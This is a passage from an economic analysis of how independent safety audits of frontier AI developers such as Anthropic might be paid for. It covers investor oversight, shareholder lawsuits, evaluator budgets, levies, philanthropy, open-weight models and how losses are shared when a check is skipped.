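These prices don't establish that investors ignored the protest or rewarded the pause. Shares in a newly listed company move for many reasons, including news about its rivals and how many shares are available to trade. Even investors who took the warnings literally might pay nearly as much as those who didn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A share worth $92 if all goes well, with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, is still worth about $83. Anyone who expects human extinction can't profit by betting against the shares, because they wouldn't survive to collect the money.

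### Investors with more access

Private investors are better placed to check, since they can refuse to invest until they have seen the evidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Private investors seldom publish what they examined, and they have missed serious problems at other companies. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised nearly $2 billion from well-known funds before it collapsed in 2022, and the executive brought in to clean up found almost no working corporate controls. Those funds missed a danger to their own money, even though they had much more reason to look for it than for a danger to the public.

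Private-market analysts consider how a developer is run. In June, PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data on private investments, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but warned that the score could drop to 5.5 depending on factors such as founder control. Such a score may help an investor judge who would decide to delay a dangerous model, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to favour a risky early release. A bank that has lent a developer $1 billion gets the same interest whether or not the release adds $20 billion to the company's value. The bank could make a regular outside safety audit a condition of the loan, as lenders commonly do with audited accounts. It could also protect itself more cheaply by taking the developer's chips as collateral, but that would not protect anyone else.

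American rules make private inspection harder once a company is listed. The company generally may not give important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and those who agree can't lawfully trade on it. A fund that paid for an inspection and found a serious fault could not sell its shares until the company disclosed the fault.

The fund could try to change the company's behaviour with its votes instead. At Apple in 2024, about 37% of votes supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. Such a proposal could not win a majority at Anthropic against the founders' wishes, because their special class of shares carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's "strategic business partners" are probably the investors best able to judge a model, but the class of shares held mainly by them normally carries no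 votes. Founder control can also protect safety work from shareholders who want faster releases, so its effect depends on what the founders want.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. This gives the trust more power than outside shareholders to demand a safety check. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he considers it a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

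### When shareholders can sue

Most investors can then only sue. Section 11 damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Suppose Anthropic had misrepresented a safety test and the shares fell to $50 when the truth came out. Buyers who had paid $83 could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion if all of them still held their shares. Anthropic could reduce the award by proving that part of the fall had another cause. If the shares were at about $120, as they were in early December, buyers who still held them would have no damages to claim. The right to sue also ends three years after the offering, but a fault in how a developer trains its models could take longer to cause a disaster.

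As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a patient or bystander harmed by Claude could not. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Delaware's courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most critical to their business. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million and a promise of better oversight. The threat of such a suit gives a developer's board a reason to ask for outside checks before anything goes wrong. But the Boeing suit came only after the crashes,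 and the directors' insurers paid the settlement to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

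## Who ends up paying for verification?

The insurers of Boeing's directors paid that settlement, but they probably recovered some of the money by charging other companies more for the same cover. Whoever pays for checks on AI models can often pass the cost on similarly, to customers, staff or taxpayers. Skipping a check can cost more than running it, and some of the people who lose money as a result will never recover it.

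### What does checking cost?

No auditor or frontier developer appears to have published the price of a full safety audit, so the best guide is the budgets of the organisations that do the checking.

Congress gave the US testing centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The institute estimated in May 2026 that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

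Britain spends far more. Its science department, DSIT, planned to give UK AISI £60 million a year (about $80 million) until 2029/30. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but did not say over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. If the government spreads the new money over the four years of the existing plan, UK AISI will have about $120 million a year.

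The nonprofits are smaller. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI, the institute that promotes audits, wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years and had raised $7.5 million by January. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. The Institute for Progress uses a lower figure of $350,000 for a technical employee in government.

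At those two rates, METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took 28 person-weeks, would have cost between $190,000 and $250,000 in staff time. An audit made up of four such investigations would cost roughly $750,000 to $1 million. Auditing all eight likely developers would cost $6 million to $8 million, less than Congress gives the testing centre. A commercial auditor would charge more to cover profit and liability insurance.

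Computing is a small part of these budgets. The Institute for Progress puts it at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which implies about $5.7 million of the $84 million. But developers already cover some of the computing bill. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies (tokens are the units in which developers meter the use of a model). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that five companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. These gifts cost a developer less than their list price, and the developer can withdraw them. An evaluator that had to pay for its own long tests of AI agents might spend a much larger share of its budget on computing.

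Expert labour is the main expense, and evaluators compete with developers for it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR's recruiting depends partly on its fundraising because of the pay AI companies offer. METR's highest-paid employee received about $244,000 in 2024. If a law suddenly required more audits, some of the extra money would raise the pay of the few people who can do them.

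Nobody seems to have published the cost of secure access either. The developer may have to provide rooms and laptops, and its staff have to find records, answer questions and prepare redactions, none of which appears on the auditor's invoice. Brundage suggests that auditors could work on the developer's laptops and rely on its security instead of building their own secure system.

### Who bears the cost after prices change?

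A yearly audit costs the same however many customers the developer has, so a developer already charging the most profitable price has no reason to change it. Its shareholders therefore bear the cost at first. If the company is profitable, taxpayers share the cost. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, deducting a $10 million audit saves the company $2.1 million in tax. A developer making losses gets no immediate tax saving. It might instead hire fewer safety staff, and the outside audit would then partly replace checks the company already did.

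Customers can still end up paying. A developer that has kept prices low to win market share has room to raise them. A fixed cost that keeps new companies out also leaves customers with fewer suppliers.

A charge on each sale reaches customers more directly. In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly this share of it:

S / (S + D)

Here S is the percentage by which developers would increase supply if the price rose by 1%, and D is the percentage by which buyers would cut their purchases. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers pay three-quarters of the charge. A bank that could easily switch to a free model has a high D and would pay a smaller share. The formula is a rough guide for frontier models, because a few companies dominate the market.

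### Five ways to pay

| Source of money | Who controls it | What happens if it stops | Who benefits without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer, within the limits of any audit law | The audit ends, unless a law requires it | Deployers, insurers and the public |
| Levy on all developers | The regulator or industry body that collects it | Every developer's audit loses funding at once | Deployers, and developers outside the levy |
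| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | Government testing shrinks, even if the risks are growing | Developers, and deployers abroad |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Evaluators cut staff when their reserves run out | Nearly everyone |
| Charges to buyers | Insurers, resellers or a buyers' association | Only buyers willing to pay for their own tests still get them | Users of free products, and other insurers |

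When developers pay their auditors, the company that creates the risk pays for checking it, but the auditor has a reason to please its client. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for administering their laws, according to Cooley, which gives no amounts. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later, so there is little experience with these charges yet. A state office employing 20 people at $350,000 each would cost $7 million a year, or $875,000 per developer if eight shared it equally, and audits would be extra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as following the same core template, so a developer can probably reuse much of its paperwork.

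The registration fee in the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would not pay for licensing verifiers or reading their reports.

A levy would break the link between a developer and its auditor's income if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Congress set a precedent in accounting after the Enron scandal, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and funded it mainly through a fee on listed companies that rises with their market value. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They also consider payment by insurers or regulators promising, but they don't recommend a particular method because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

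Public funding depends on politics, even when legislators agree that it is needed. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the US testing centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will need closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that a House rule barred members from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress must appropriate the money separately. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for at least $100 million a year whether the government does the vetting itself or licenses private verifiers.

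American companies benefit from tests that British taxpayers fund. Transformer found that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the US centre. The US centre may have found some that the developers did not mention. An American hospital using one of those models still benefits from the British work without paying for it. UK AISI also gives money to METR, so British taxpayers help fund its work on American developers too.

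Philanthropy has paid for much of the work that neither governments nor buyers would fund. The Audacious Project, a funding programme run by TED, supported METR and the research institution RAND in 2024, as METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced. But this money can stop at any time. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. It has since raised far more, but its donors have no duty to renew their support.

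A few donors also have a lot of influence. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AVERI. AVERI says no donor provides most of its money. It accepts donations from current non-executive employees of frontier developers, whereas METR now refuses them.

METR refuses money from AI companies, but some of its funding is linked to Anthropic investors. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Eric Schmidt, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. This doesn't show that either of them influenced METR's findings.

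Buyers have paid for little verification so far. One exception is AIUC, a start-up that ties its insurance to the AIUC-1 standard and has donated to AVERI. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC values audits as a way to check whether companies follow the standards it writes. If AIUC recovers its donation through premiums, its customers are already paying a little towards verification.

### A $10 million audit at two developers

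Suppose a deep audit, with evaluators inside the company all year, costs $10 million. That is about ten times the estimate for four investigations, and enough to pay 28 people $350,000 each. The audit would cost 2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law, and 0.02% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

If both companies keep 10% of their revenue as profit, the audit takes a fifth of the smaller company's profit and 0.2% of the larger one's. The smaller company also has a reason to stay below the threshold. At a 10% margin, it would need another $100 million in sales to recover the cost of the audit, so it would make more profit on revenue of $499 million than on $590 million. Few frontier developers would hold back their growth for long, but one close to the threshold might delay a product.

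A levy on revenue could remove most of this disadvantage. The two audits cost $20 million in total, and the two companies have combined revenue of $50.5 billion, so a levy of about 0.04% would cover both audits. The smaller developer would pay $198,000 and the larger one $19.8 million. The larger developer could object to paying for a rival's audit, but the levy would be a tiny share of its revenue, and a disaster at the rival could damage the whole industry.

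The example probably exaggerates the burden on the smaller company, because there would be fewer models and staff to examine. But some costs do not shrink with revenue. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes about as much work for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Brundage and colleagues warn that small companies unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to release a product.

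### Models that earn their developers nothing

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying the developer. A company could therefore release one of the world's most capable models, reach millions of users, and have almost no revenue to pay an auditor.

The Illinois law would not require an audit of such a company, because its revenue threshold is $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a compliance audit is lower, at $50 million over three years, but a developer that spent $5 billion on AI and earned $40 million in that time would still be exempt. A company such as Meta would meet the thresholds because the laws count revenue from its other businesses.

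Open-weight models are cheaper to test in one respect, because evaluators can download them without negotiating for access. But after release, the developer can't recall copies and users can remove safeguards. The most valuable check therefore must happen before release, when outsiders still need the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues describe open-weight developers as less consistent about inviting outside assessors, and said in January 2026 that they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

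Governments have paid for some verification after models were released. American and British taxpayers funded the July tests of Kimi K3, although a Chinese company made the model. A levy on cloud companies that sell access to open-weight models could recover some of the cost from users, but not from those who run the models on their own computers. Public money is probably the only way to fund tests of open-weight models regardless of who profits from them.

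### Who pays when nobody checks?

Suppose that a developer skips a check and a fault in its model causes $10 billion of harm. Of this, $2 billion falls on 1,000 deployers and $8 billion on people outside those companies. The developer has $3 billion in assets and $300 million of insurance, and the courts find it liable. The deployers' contracts entitle each of them to no more than the $300,000 it paid in fees that year, and their own insurance excludes AI. The losses might then divide as follows:

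| Who bears it | Amount | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | $3 billion | They lose the company |
| The developer's insurers | $0.3 billion | They pay up to the policy limit |
| Deployers | $2.7 billion | They recover $0.3 billion of their own losses and pay victims $1 billion |
| Taxpayers | $1.5 billion | They fund emergency aid, medical care and benefits |
| Victims | $2.5 billion | Nobody compensates them |

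In this example, the developer's shareholders and insurers would together save only 33 cents of every dollar of expected loss that a check prevented. Victims and taxpayers would together save 40 cents, but neither has a contract with the developer that would let them demand the check. This is the strongest economic argument for paying for some verification with public money. But taxpayers would then be subsidising a company whose product puts them at risk, which a levy on developers would avoid.

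How the losses are divided depends heavily on the developer's wealth. A developer with $50 billion could pay all $8 billion of the victims' losses if they proved their case, but the contracts would still leave deployers with $1.7 billion of their own losses. Even the richest developer might pay the victims nothing if they could not prove that the missing check would have prevented the harm.

Taxpayers could also bear part of the developer's costs. Businesses can usually deduct the damages they pay from their taxable profits, but not most government fines. A profitable developer that paid $8 billion in damages might therefore save up to $1.7 billion in federal tax.

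### Does verification pay for itself?

Supporters of audits argue that companies will use AI more widely if they have good reason to trust it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to encourage investment and adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals. HM Treasury similarly says that spending on its October security package, which also covers biosecurity and cyber defence, will give investors confidence and "help drive adoption".

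A large developer needs only a small percentage increase in sales to pay for an audit. If 40 cents of each extra dollar in sales is profit, a $10 million audit pays for itself once it brings in $25 million of new sales. That is a 0.05% increase for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and a 5% increase for one with $500 million.

But neither Brundage and colleagues nor HM Treasury measures the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic grew to their present size with very few outside audits, so a lack of verification has not stopped most customers from buying. It may have stopped more cautious customers, such as hospitals that want better evidence before they let a model alter prescriptions. Experience with SOC 2 reports suggests that vendors will pay for a check when large customers refuse to buy without one, but it does not show that those customers bought more software overall.

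An increase in one developer's sales could also overstate the benefit of an audit to society. If a bank chooses an audited model over an unaudited rival, its developer gains a customer but the bank uses no more AI than before. An honest audit will also sometimes reduce adoption by revealing that a model is unsuitable for a task. That would save customers and bystanders from harm, but it would appear as a loss in a measure based on sales.

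Measuring the effect will be difficult even after the Illinois audits begin. A 0.05% change in revenue would be too small to detect among the much larger swings of a fast-growing company, and the largest developers will all start their audits at about the same time, leaving no similar group for comparison. A company that resells several models could run a better test by showing a developer's audit report to a random half of its prospective customers, then comparing how many in each half bought access to a model and what work they gave it.
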